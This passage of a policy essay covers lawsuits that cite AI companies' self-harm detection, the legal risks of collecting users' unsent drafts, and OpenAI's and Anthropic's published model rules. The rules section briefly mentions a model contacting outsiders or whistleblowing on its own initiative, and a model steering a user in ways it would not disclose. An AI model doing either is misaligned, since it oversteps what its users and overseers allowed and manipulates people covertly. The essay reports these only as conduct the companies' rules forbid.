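Families suing companies have begun to cite the companies' own detection systems as evidence. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

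The family of a girl wounded in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in a Canadian court, arguing that it should have given a warning. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for content about violence. It had considered telling the police but decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan.

Other cases depend less on what a company noticed. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI over his death, arguing mainly that the product's design was dangerous. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

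All these cases involve sent messages, but a record that a company received a suicidal draft, or that its software flagged one, could be used the same way in court. The family's lawyers would ask why the company scored the text but did not act on it.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company that collects abandoned drafts can face claims for reading them and for ignoring them. The table gives a rough estimate of both risks.

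| What the company does with a draft | Risk from collecting it | Risk from failing to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps it on the user's device | Very low | Low |
| Sends it to its own server for autocomplete, then discards it | Moderate, and higher in Europe | Low, unless software flags the text |
| Passes it to an outside supplier | High without everyone's prior consent | Depends on what the supplier detects |
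| Scans it for danger and does nothing | High without prior consent | Highest |
| Scans it for danger and asks the user | High without prior consent | Lower, if the question is a good one |

When users consent, a company faces less legal risk for collecting their drafts but can face more for failing to help. Users who have agreed to let an assistant look for signs of danger will expect it to respond, and their families may say that they relied on it. A cautious company will therefore choose the option in the first row, even if some of its users would prefer the one in the last.

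When a company doesn't look at withdrawn text, users who think by typing benefit, as do people whose partners or employers might see a warning on the screen. The company also gets a cheap way to avoid lawsuits. People who type a plea for help but can't bring themselves to send it are worse off. Because the company has no record of them, they are hard to count and unlikely to have anyone lobby on their behalf.

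The same incentive is more worrying for sent messages. If every flag can become evidence, a company might run fewer checks on what users tell it openly. The companion chatbot laws counter this by making detection compulsory. By contrast, American law requires online providers to report images of child sexual abuse that they know about, but not to search for them. Applying that approach to drafts would keep the incentive not to look. Legislators could weaken that incentive by protecting companies that read drafts only with consent and respond as promised.

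### Companies' own rules for their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) and Anthropic's constitution (January 2026 version) are public documents that describe how the companies' models should behave. Both favour user autonomy and privacy, and under both, the model should point people at risk towards help. Neither has a rule about unsent, edited or deleted text.

Some of Anthropic's general rules for Claude still bear on deleted text. Anthropic wants Claude to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever there is a risk to life, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. So if a business passed users' drafts to Claude and told it to ignore them, Claude might still respond to a suicidal one. Anthropic also warns in Claude's constitution that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't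 be comfortable disclosing. That counts against adjusting an answer because of deleted words without telling the user.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both wary of models that contact outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing, and Anthropic wants Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Neither rule stops the company itself from alerting someone, as OpenAI does through Trusted Contact.

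The Model Spec's closest rule on retracted messages is that a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. This covers a cancelled request, such as a flight booking, but it doesn't settle whether a model may still consider information, such as "My partner hits me", after the user asks it to disregard the message.
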